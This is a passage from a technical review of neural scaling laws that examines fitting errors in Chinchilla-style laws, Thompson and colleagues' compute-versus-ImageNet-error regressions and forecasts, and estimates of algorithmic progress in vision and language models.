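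Later work supports an exponent near 0.50. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann's allocation after changing the original analysis in several ways. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that model size and data grow at nearly equal rates even in Transformers with only two layers, provided the parameter count includes the embedding.

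None of these errors showed up as a poor straight-line fit on log-log axes. All ten fits in the table have an R² of at least 0.993, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the first RefinedWeb exponent is 0.82 to 0.85. That interval accounts for random noise in the runs, but not for a mistake that affects small models more than large ones.

### An error in one of Hoffmann's fits

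Of Hoffmann's three methods, the three-term loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gave the lowest exponent for the best model size. *Chinchilla Scaling* attributes this method's disagreement with the other two to the curve fitting. The Epoch AI team recovered 245 runs from the positions and colors of the dots in one of Hoffmann's plots, excluded five outliers, and refitted the formula.

| Quantity | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
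|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Hoffmann's program averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. The resulting numbers were so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains the very narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding introduced another error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

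The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

The correction also changes how quickly loss falls with compute. The exponent αβ/(α + β) rises from 0.155 to 0.178, so halving the excess loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute instead of about 90. This change involved no new training runs. With unrounded constants, the original fit and the refit predict similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.92 and 1.97, but the excess above the floor is 0.23 in the original and 0.16 in the refit. Fits that nearly agree on total loss can therefore differ substantially on how much of it more compute could remove.

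### Choices that change the fitted law

Approach 2 trains several model sizes at each fixed compute budget. Researchers usually fit a parabola to the losses at one budget, plotted against the logarithm of model size, and take its lowest point as the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this gives biased estimates even on synthetic data without noise. The true curve is asymmetric whenever α and β differ, so the parabola's lowest point lies to one side of the real optimum.

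The bias is small for Hoffmann's published exponents. If the tested models range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the method underestimates the best amount of data by 5.1 percent at 10²⁴ FLOP. A range from half to twice the best size reduces the error to 0.3 percent. The percentage error is the same at every budget, so it doesn't change the exponent. The exponent does change if the tested sizes are centered on the optimum at small budgets but drift away from it at large ones. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this drift in the published curves of three prominent studies, including Hoffmann's.

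Czech and colleagues estimated the cost for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, the largest of which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Approach 2, applied to Meta's published small runs, gives an optimal number of training tokens about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the three-term formula does. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the budget, or about $1.4 million, assuming Hoffmann's formula is correct. The two methods nearly agreed once the researchers removed off-center runs and budgets where the loss curve was too flat to locate a minimum.

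Their preferred method fits the whole formula at once, but it also requires choices. On the reconstructed Hoffmann runs below 10²¹ FLOP, it gives α = 0.351, β = 0.459 and a floor of 1.91. Those values imply an exponent of 0.57 for the best model size and 0.20 for the loss, compared with 0.51 and 0.178 in the Epoch AI refit. The two analyses differ in which runs they include and how heavily they weight large errors.

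Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, examined how often readers can check such choices. Of the 51 scaling papers in their survey, 45 give a numerical law, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve and 19 provide analysis code. They also fitted many laws to Hoffmann's reconstructed runs, Porian's data and new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that every choice they varied affected the result.

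In some cases, the starting assumptions determined the answer. Keeping only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter produced a recommended ratio below 18 at large budgets, and keeping only runs with at least 22 produced one above 22. When Li and colleagues started their search for constants at Hoffmann's published values, it ended almost exactly there, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit to the same data. They also tried Kaplan's formula for the loss, which consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspected that this was partly because the original paper left out details.

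### Small models need the most tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that hyperparameter tuning matters more than any other choice in small experiments. They trained language models of 4 million to 34 million parameters under many randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and tested it on models with up to 268 million parameters. With 4 settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

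Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Trying four random settings therefore gives about a 28 percent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 percent chance with the larger one. Light tuning makes small models look worse than they are, which makes the fitted curve too steep.

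Porian and colleagues saw the same pattern. At their smallest budgets, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by as much as 0.5 per token, but neither made much difference at their largest budgets. In Kaplan's setup, poor tuning raised the losses of small models, while leaving the head out of the count understated their compute. These two errors happened to offset each other, so the resulting loss curve nearly coincided with the corrected one. An accurate loss forecast is therefore weak evidence that the method is sound.

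Lourie and colleagues' results on counting parameters seem to contradict Pearce and Song's because the two groups evaluated different things. Lourie and colleagues tried six definitions of model size and found that each gave a law that predicted the loss reasonably well, while Pearce and Song studied the exponent for the best model size. Several definitions can predict the loss about equally well and still lead to different recommended splits of the compute budget.

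Careful tuning of small models takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But careful tuning does not make the floor easy to estimate. When Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at four small model sizes, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors.

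Whether the fitted curves share a floor can reverse a comparison between two architectures. Lourie and colleagues compared Transformers that rescale the signal before each processing step with ones that rescale it afterward. Rescaling before each step worked better at the sizes they tested. When each design is fitted with its own floor, the curves eventually cross and rescaling afterward works better, but with a shared floor, rescaling before stays ahead.

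### How far apart the loss exponents are

Two later analyses support the view that much of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's loss exponents comes from conventions such as leaving out the loss floor. Kaplan's exponent before the batch-size adjustment was 0.057. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's law over Kaplan's model sizes, leaving out embedding parameters and the floor, they got 0.066 with the original constants and 0.069 with the refitted ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that a power law with no floor, fitted to Hoffmann's data, has an exponent of about 0.05.

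Subtracting a floor does not make the studies agree, however. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of only about 0.1 for their tuned runs, and another model with 901 million parameters fell on the predicted trend. The next table compares this exponent with those from the other fits that subtract a floor. Each fit has its own floor, so the excess to be halved differs between rows.

| Runs | Fit | Loss exponent | Compute needed to halve the excess |
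|---|---|---|---|
| Porian's tuned models | Porian and colleagues | About 0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| Hoffmann's models | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | About 90 times |
| Hoffmann's models | *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.178 | About 49 times |
| Hoffmann's models below 10²¹ FLOP | Czech and colleagues | 0.20 | About 33 times |
| Two-layer Transformers, short passages | *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 0.212 | About 26 times |

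Porian's low value is probably due in part to the constant learning rate in the tuned runs. In Porian's other experiments, decaying the learning rate seemed to make the loss fall faster as compute grew. Porian's models were also smaller than most of Hoffmann's, which makes the loss floor harder to estimate.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, can also change the exponent even when the architecture stays the same, because vocabulary size affects small models more than large ones. Porian's vocabulary had 50,432 tokens. Cutting it to 32,000, the size Hoffmann used, would remove about a third of the parameters counted in Porian's smallest model but only 3 percent of those in the largest. Compute per token would fall by the same proportions, so the curve's slope would change even if the losses did not. By contrast, if a tokenizer made every token 10 percent longer and the loss per token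 rose in proportion, the whole curve would move up and its slope would stay the same.

Training data can have a similar effect. The average loss on a mixture of code and prose combines two curves, and if one falls faster than the other, the slope of the average depends on their proportions. Exponents do vary with the data, and they changed when Henighan and colleagues altered only the resolution of their images. The effect may be small for similar kinds of web text. In Porian's experiments, the model-size exponents for the two collections never differed by more than 0.03 after the same correction.

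Researchers can also mistakenly attribute a result to the data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a model-size exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's models saw the text repeatedly, because it contains only about 30 billion tokens.

For Transformers that predict text, the exponents range from about 0.05 to 0.07 when the fitted curve has no floor and from about 0.1 to 0.21 when it has one. Differences in tuning, counting or curve fitting could therefore explain all of a twofold gap between an experimental slope and one fitted to published models, even if both sets of models improved with compute at the same rate.

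## Regressions of benchmark error on compute across published papers

The best-known slope for published models comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Thompson and colleagues released the paper in July 2020 and a much-revised version in July 2022, with more papers, new regressions and a different way of counting operations. In both versions they conclude that much of deep learning's progress came from growth in computing power, and that continuing this way will soon cost too much. The slopes, and the forecasts based on them, differ between the versions.

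### How the team measured compute

Thompson and colleagues searched a preprint server for papers on each benchmark, read them by hand, and recorded accuracy, network size, number of operations, hardware and training time wherever a paper gave them. They often looked up a processor's speed in the manufacturer's specifications. The 2020 version of their analysis drew on 1,058 papers about image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text). The 2022 version drew on 1,527 papers and added tasks such as face detection. They included only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, so their analysis leaves out generative language models such as GPT-3.

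Few papers gave enough detail about compute. The 2022 search found 785 models. The team could count the operations for 91 of them and estimate the hardware use for 114, but could do both for only 11. CIFAR-100, a popular dataset of small images, supplied 71 models, none with a usable compute figure. The argument therefore relies mostly on ImageNet, which supplied 208 models, 80 of them with an operation count.

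The 2022 version uses two measures of compute, each summed over pretraining, training and fine-tuning:

- network operations = epochs × passes per epoch × operations per pass
- hardware burden = number of processors × speed × running time

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Hardware burden needs less information but is less precise, because it counts the computation the processors could have done. If a run leaves its chips idle half the time, this measure gives twice the compute it actually used. Thompson and colleagues also included the compute used for architecture search, in which developers train many candidate networks to find a good design. For the Evolved Transformer, a translation system, the search took more than 2 million GPU hours. Some researchers object that a search is done only once and reduces the compute needed to run the finished model. Thompson and colleagues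 replied that it is still part of the initial compute used for training.

In 2020 the team had counted only the operations in a single pass through the network. If a paper gave just the number of parameters, they estimated the operations from that. This older measure describes the size of a network and not its training compute, since a network uses the same number of operations per pass whether it is trained for one day or ten.

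### The ImageNet slope

Both versions fit a power law without a floor on the error. Thompson and colleagues define performance as 1/error and usually report 1/b, the reciprocal of the exponent. Compute grows as performance raised to the power 1/b, so if 1/b is 9, halving the error takes 2⁹, or about 500, times the compute.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models in the regression | 51 | 80 |
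| Measure of compute | Operations in one pass | Operations in all of training |
| Slope of log error against log compute | −0.11 | −0.082 |
| Power of performance | 9 | 12.1 |
| 95 percent interval for the power | 7 to 13.9 | 10.6 to 14.1 |
| Share of variance explained | 43% | 71% |
| Compute needed to halve the error | About 500 times | About 4,400 times |

The 2022 text rounds the slope to −0.08, which changes the power to 12.5 and means that halving the error takes more than 5,000 times the compute. The interval matters more than this rounding, because it corresponds to a range of about 1,500 to about 17,500 times.

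Comparing two well-known models gives a rough check. AlexNet started the deep-learning boom in image classification in 2012, and by 2018 NASNet-A, designed by an automated search, had half its error rate. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), a magazine article based on the first version, reports that the halving took more than 1,000 times as much computing, which corresponds to a power of about 10. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase in computing, and the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer.

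The higher power in 2022 is more likely to come from the new sample of models than from the change of measure. The change of measure could raise the power, because teams that build larger networks often train them for longer as well. Total operations then grow faster than operations per pass, so the same fall in error gives a shallower slope. But when Thompson and colleagues went back to operations per pass for one comparison in the 2022 version, the power for the whole field was still 12.2. The two results are statistically compatible, because the wide 2020 interval included 12.

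The team also ran a regression aimed at the most efficient 10 percent of models instead of the average one. It gave a power of 11 in the 2020 version and 11.9 in the 2022 version, so models close to the state of the art seem to follow much the same slope as the rest. The team also tried a curve in which compute grows exponentially with performance. In the 2022 version, this curve explained 62 percent of the variance, against 71 percent for the power law, so the data only mildly favor a power law over a steeper rise in compute.

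### Three years of algorithms for ten times the compute

Newer models have better methods as well as more compute. To account for this, Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the regression. In the 2022 data the result was:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.065 · log₁₀(compute) − 0.022 · year

Ten times the compute lowers the left side by 0.065, and one year of better algorithms lowers it by 0.022. One year therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.022/0.065), or about 2.2. Three years lower the left side by 0.066, so the team reported that three years of better algorithms equal ten times the compute.

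The 2020 coefficients were −0.11 for compute and −0.04 for the year, and 3 × 0.04/0.11 = 1.09 gives nearly the same answer. The agreement is partly luck, because the standard error of the 2020 year coefficient is a quarter of the coefficient itself, and the compute variable in that regression was operations per pass. The equation is also correct only if a year of progress has the same value in compute at every scale.

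In the 2022 data, adding the year also lowers the compute slope from 0.082 to 0.065 and raises the power from 12.1 to 15.5. If methods stopped improving, halving the error would take about 46,000 times the compute instead of 4,400. The three coefficients imply that a model with ten times the compute was on average about nine months newer (0.017/0.022 = 0.77 years), so the simple slope includes the effect of nine months of better methods. In the 2020 data, adding the year did not change the compute slope, although the year explained another 12 percent of the variance.

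Thompson and colleagues found the efficiency gains somewhat encouraging but concluded that they did not remove the problem, since compute remained a strong predictor when the regression included the year. The calculation supports that conclusion, because algorithms improving by a factor of 2.2 a year would take about 11 years to supply the 4,400-fold increase needed to halve the error.

### The other benchmarks

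Outside ImageNet, too few papers reported operations, so the team used hardware burden.

| Benchmark | Task | Power in 2020 (models) | Power in 2022 (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Image classification | About 14 (13) | 10.8 (104) |
| MS COCO | Object detection | About 50 (33) | 16.0 (20) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Question answering | 7.7 (16) | 10.5 (12) |
| CoNLL 2003 | Named-entity recognition | About 50 (13) | 37.2 (12) |
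| WMT 2014, English to French | Translation | About 50 (13) | No reliable estimate |

These powers are much less certain than the main ImageNet result. The estimate for object detection fell from about 50 to 16 in two years, and the 2022 interval for named-entity recognition runs from 20 to 200. Some of the slopes are so close to zero that a tiny change in the slope changes the power a lot. A slope of 0.02 gives a power of 50, while 0.03 gives 33. For translation, the team decided in 2022 that the models' compute varied too little to estimate a slope.

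The increase from 13 to 104 ImageNet models also adds less evidence than it seems to. Only 36 of the ImageNet models in the 2022 data had the information needed to calculate hardware burden. For the others, the team estimated it from network operations, using a line fitted to the 11 models that had both measures. About two-thirds of the points therefore come from the same operation counts as the main regression, so the similar power of 10.8 is only partly independent support for it. The team also applied this line to seven object-detection models, although it was fitted only to image classifiers.

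"Error" also means something different on each benchmark. For translation, it is 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. Thompson and colleagues noted that even a human translator may not score 100, so no system can eliminate all of this error, and a line fitted without allowing for this minimum error is flatter. The difference between the powers, 50 for translation and 7.7 for question answering, is therefore not evidence that translation is harder to improve with compute.

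### The fourth-power bound

To judge whether a power of 9 or 12 is high, Thompson and colleagues worked out the lowest power that theory would allow. Suppose a developer wants predictions k times as accurate:

1. In general, the typical size of a prediction error falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The developer needs at least k² times as much data.
2. Deep networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must also grow at least k² times.
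3. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least k² × k² = k⁴ times.

Under this bound, halving the error could take as little as 16 times the compute. The observed increases were hundreds or thousands of times. The team found this gap encouraging because undiscovered methods might close some of it.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" uses a simulation to illustrate how much more data and computation large, flexible models need. The true relationship depended on 10 variables out of 1,000. A model given only the right 10 reached a certain accuracy with 15 observations, while one that had to consider all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, a penalty that pushes a model toward using few variables, cut this to 175. It reduced computation much less, because the model still had to process every variable. A model built by an imperfect expert, with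 nine of the right variables and one wrong one, learns quickly but then stops improving, so the flexible model eventually overtakes it.

The bound is a rough calculation, as the team acknowledged, and its first two steps don't always hold. In some of the theory that Hestness and colleagues compared with their experiments, error falls as 1/n, which would reduce the fourth power to a square. The second step fits Noisy Student, a 2019 image classifier with 480 million parameters and 1.2 million labeled images, but not Chinchilla, which trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The compute in step 3 still grows as the square of the data if parameters and data grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. So the fourth power is a reasonable reference point for the observed slopes, but developers could in principle do better on some problems.

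### The dispute over earlier scaling research

In July 2020, within days of the first version's release, the independent writer Gwern criticized it in an online discussion. Gwern found it amazing that Thompson and colleagues had tried to estimate how performance scales with compute from scattered results picked out of the literature, while ignoring the controlled experiments on fixed architectures. The first version's 97 references do omit both Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper had appeared six months earlier. Another commenter later defended the paper by pointing to its tables of earlier scaling studies, but conceded after Gwern replied that those tables came from the 2022 version.

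The 2022 version compares the paper with 13 others, including those by Kaplan and Hestness and their colleagues. A table sorts them by whether they count the compute for training or for using a model, cover one benchmark or many, vary one model or compare different ones, and relate performance to compute or track only one of the two. Thompson and colleagues place their own work between two groups of studies. Comparing many models on one benchmark avoids a problem with each group. Experiments on a single model miss inventions that the experimenters did not try. Histories of AI compute cover many inventions but often mix tasks, so a rise in compute may only mean that researchers moved from labeling photographs to playing Go.

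If the method captures innovation, error should fall faster with compute across the field than within any one model family. The team expected this but did not find it. Error fell much faster across NASNet models of different sizes, with a power of 5.3, than across the field, with a power of 12.2. It also fell faster within the ResNet family, an older and widely used design. EfficientNet, a family close to the state of the art at most sizes, had a power of 12.3, about the same as the field's.

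They attribute this to experimenters often beginning with an excellent model and shrinking it. A steep slope may then mean only that the small versions are poor. In their extreme example, a model that became useless after losing a single operation would seem to scale enormously well. They also extended the NASNet line to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models at the time. The extended line predicted an error rate of 6.85 percent, more than two percentage points better than the actual record, which they took as a strong sign that NASNet would not keep scaling so well.

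The worry about weak small models is justified, since Lourie and colleagues later found that light tuning hurts small language models most and makes their curves too steep. But this tuning problem doesn't affect every controlled experiment. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller models trained by the same method. The NASNet projection is also weak evidence, because it extends a power law with no error floor into a region where Zhai and colleagues' controlled curve flattens out, at about 9 percent error, and any model family with a steep slope would fail that test.

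Gwern was not impressed by the additions but granted that the paper now acknowledged earlier research and tried to defend its different approach. The defense does show that the field's published results contain something that experiments on one model leave out, but it doesn't show that the fitted slope is a better guide to future performance, which has to be judged from the forecasts.

### The forecasts and the record since

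Both versions extend the hardware-burden lines to lower error rates. Besides the power law, the team used an exponential curve in which each equal increase in 1/error multiplies the required compute by the same factor. The 2020 figures below are converted from billions of operations to FLOP.

| ImageNet error | 2020, power law | 2020, exponential | 2022, power law | 2022, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
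| 11.5% (best in 2020) | 10²³ | 10²³ | | |
| 9.0% (best in 2022) | | | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | 10³⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | 10¹²⁹ | 10³³ | 10⁹² |

Thompson and colleagues considered the two curves about equally good fits to the data, yet in the 2022 version the curves' estimates for 1 percent error differ by 59 orders of magnitude. The forecasts are also sensitive to new data. Between the versions, the power-law estimate for 5 percent error fell a hundredfold, and the estimated cost of training such a model fell from about $100 billion to about $1 billion.

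The 2021 magazine article made the higher price of $100 billion widely known. It also stated that compute grows with the ninth power of performance, but that figure comes from the regression on operations per pass, while the $100 billion comes from the regression on hardware burden, which has a power of 14. Cutting error from 11.5 to 5 percent takes about 100,000 times the compute with a power of 14, but only about 1,800 times with a power of 9. The lower power would have put the price near $2 billion.

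Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They argued that researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on the problem, and that the extrapolation was useful because it showed the size of the challenge. Failure to reach 5 percent error therefore can't refute them. The drop in error from 11.5 to 9 percent is a fairer test, because researchers achieved it within two years. With a power of 14, that drop should have taken (11.5/9)¹⁴ ≈ 30 times the compute.

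The record models of those years used much less than that. Noisy Student, with an error rate of 11.6 percent, trained for six days on about 1,000 TPU v3 chips, or roughly 12,000 core-days. Meta Pseudo Labels, which took the error below 10 percent, used the same number of chips for 11 days. That is 1.8 times the hardware time, whereas a power of 14 implies at least 8 times as much compute. The experiments by Zhai and colleagues reached 9.55 percent, and their largest runs took more than 10,000 core-days, the same order of magnitude as Noisy Student. A power of 14 implies about 15 times the compute to go from 11.6 to 9.55 percent.

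At 10²³ FLOP, the 2022 fitted line gives an error rate of 9 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 2020 line. That shift is equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute, but at the team's own rate of algorithmic progress, two years would account for a factor of only about 5. Most of the shift must have another cause, most likely that the 2020 line was fitted to so few models.

With 13 models, the 95 percent interval for the 2020 power runs from roughly 8 to 50, so the forecast for reaching 9 percent error ranged from 7 to about 200,000 times the compute. A typical model's error rate also differed from the fitted value by a factor of about 1.3, which is as large as the whole improvement from 11.5 to 9 percent. A few record models can't show that the slope was wrong, but they do show that it was of little use for predicting how much compute the next record would need.

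Forecasts by date did worse. The 2021 article extended the trend in record error rates and predicted 5 percent by 2025. Gabriel Manso, one of the paper's four authors, said in a talk summarized by Gill (2024) in *CCC @ AAAS* that the trend led to 5 percent in 2026 and 3 percent in 2029, and that the real limit was the ability to build more powerful computers. In May 2026, the top entry on Codesota's public leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, had 91.0 percent accuracy (9.0 percent error). It was still CoCa, the model that held the record in the 2022 version. The leaderboard lists only 22 results and may miss a slightly better one, but an error rate near 5 percent would be hard to overlook.

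Researchers have kept improving image models in other ways. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) notes that EVA-02 passed 90 percent with 304 million parameters. Noisy Student had 480 million. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 percent, a record for frozen networks with a simple classifier trained on top. The best result in *ViT-5* (2026) for a model trained only on ImageNet images is 86.0 percent, so the overall record also depends on large outside image collections.

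The stall at 9 percent fits the prediction that progress would languish, but cost is probably not the main reason. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a third of what the 2022 power law requires for 5 percent error. Companies now use that much compute for language models but have not used it for ImageNet.

Models have less and less room to improve on ImageNet. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) cites estimates that about 20 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and that 15 to 21 percent of the images contain objects from several categories although only one counts as correct. Under a scoring rule that accepts any correct label, leading models had passed 95 percent accuracy by 2023. A model would have to reproduce many of the annotators' mistakes to reach 1 percent error on the original labels.

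## Estimates that separate compute from algorithmic progress

Thompson and colleagues separated the effect of compute from that of better methods by adding the year of publication to their ImageNet regression. Several later studies separate the two effects with a full scaling law and convert the time trend into a yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach the same result. The estimated reduction depends heavily on the slope of performance against compute.

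A researcher who underestimates how steeply loss falls with compute will overestimate algorithmic progress. In an invented example, developers use four times as much compute each year, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, and loss falls with an exponent of 0.05. Effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, then grows 12-fold a year. If the researcher mistakenly puts the exponent at 0.04, effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year to produce the same fall in loss. Because actual compute still grows fourfold, the researcher would estimate the yearly gain from better methods as 5.6-fold instead of threefold.

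### Training to a fixed target

Retraining old and new models to the same accuracy gives an estimate of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on a scaling slope. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They counted the training operations each model needed to match AlexNet's 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet. A model scored an image correctly if any of its five best guesses was right. They mostly ran public versions of well-known models with the recommended settings and little tuning.

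EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per epoch. Over the seven years between them, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. The traditional rate of improvement in computer chips would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The figure of 44 depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. Many newer models first hit the target at epoch 31, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate. Hernandez and Brown switched them to a smoother schedule, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

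How fast the compute needed fell depended more on the task than on the accuracy target. The compute needed to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 model, halved every 17 months. In translation, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, equivalent to halving the compute every six months.

This method works only for results that an old model reached. It can't show how much compute a 2012 method would need to match a 2019 record. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the amount would often be enormous and that the factor of 44 might greatly understate progress. Estimating that amount requires a scaling law.

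### A time trend for image classifiers

The first such model came from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They used a dataset of 124 ImageNet models that builds on Thompson and colleagues' collection, and fitted this formula:

accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_compute · log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year · (year − 2012) + β_data · log(training images)

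The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies two such values, so a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low. The year appears in both C and D, as if each year gave developers extra compute and extra images.

The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, so one year has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8 (e raised to the power 0.159/0.154). After refitting to many random resamples of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu reported an average halving time of nine months (95 percent interval 4 to 25 months), equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 a year. The coefficient β_year was close to zero, so nearly all the progress appeared as better use of compute.

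Erdil and Besiroglu's estimated halving time of nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. They attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, which older methods can reach with enough compute. Their fitted model gives this explanation little support. It implies a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level when only the top guess counts, and 6.7 months for 80 percent. The halving time falls sharply only near the record accuracy, reaching 0.7 months at 88 percent. A simpler explanation is that the nine-month estimate is imprecise, since its interval includes 16 months.

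Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to past improvements. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the three are added, because extra compute helps more once data is plentiful. They therefore averaged the shares over all six possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 percent of the improvement between pairs of well-known models, and compute for roughly 30 to 55 percent. Algorithms had the largest share for early models.

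The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate. The dataset had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and Erdil and Besiroglu warned readers not to conclude that the rate had been constant.

### The same idea for language models

Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models published from 2012 to 2023. They collected results on passages from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They found over 400 models through about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own, and 231 of these models had all the necessary information. They used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate the fit.

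Their formula is Hoffmann's three-term law without the floor, plus two factors that shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year · (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y₀))

L, N, D, α and β have the same meanings as in Hoffmann's law, but A and B have different values for each benchmark. Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. The new coefficients α_year and β_year describe how quickly the loss falls over time when N and D are fixed.

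The time factors have the same effect as multiplying N and D by amounts that grow exponentially:

effective parameters = N · e^((α_year/α) · (Y − Y₀))

effective data = D · e^((β_year/β) · (Y − Y₀))

Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The time in years for the compute requirement to halve is

ln 2 / (α_year/α + β_year/β)

The fit gave 0.038 for β_year and 0.030 for β, so effective data grew by a factor of e^(0.038/0.030), or about 3.5, each year. With α_year almost zero, these values give a halving time of about six and a half months. The median over resampled datasets was 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

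Almost all the measured progress is therefore in the data term, but this split is unreliable. In the resampled fits, a higher α_year usually came with a lower β_year, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the progress to the parameter term, though the total was more stable. The formula also can't distinguish better training text from algorithms that learn more from the same text.

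### Choosing among formulas

Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions of the formula. Some left out progress in parameters or in data, some gave each benchmark its own exponents or its own rate of progress, and some let the exponents change over time. They combined each version with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, giving 90 specifications. To test a specification, they left out one language model, fitted the formula to the others and predicted that model's loss, then repeated this for every model in the dataset.

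The preferred version had an average squared error of 0.048. Another version had a slightly lower error, 0.042, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each benchmark. Hoffmann's law with no time trend had a higher error, about 0.063, so models improved over time in ways that their size and data don't explain.

The test was much less decisive about the form of the improvement. A formula in which progress came only from exponents that changed over time did about as badly as one with no progress, and Ho and colleagues concluded that this effect was negligible. But a version with a steady time trend and separate exponents for Transformers had errors of 0.044 to 0.045, slightly lower than the preferred version's 0.047 to 0.048. The data therefore don't rule out that Transformers scale differently from older designs.

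A version that used only total compute was worse at predicting the missing losses. It also gave a compute exponent of only 0.004 and halving times of one to five months. As in the invented example, a slope that is too flat makes the estimated progress too fast. The formula treats a one-parameter model trained on an enormous amount of text as equal to a balanced model with the same compute, and the published models differ greatly in their balance of parameters and data.

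The compute exponent is uncertain even in the preferred version. Ho and colleagues put it at roughly 0.05, close to Kaplan's, but their central values for α and β imply only about 0.02 when model size and data are optimally balanced. The 90 percent interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. If β_year stays at 0.038, effective data grows 6.7-fold a year at the low end and 2.1-fold at the high end.

### Eight months, and 22,000-fold

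To account for uncertainty about the formula, Ho and colleagues pooled the results from most versions of it. The median halving time was 7.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months. The headline figure of about eight months corresponds to a yearly factor of roughly 3, and the interval to factors from 1.5 to 64. The preferred formula in the first version of the paper gave 8.4 months, with a narrower interval. The team later corrected errors in the data and pooled a wider range of formulas.

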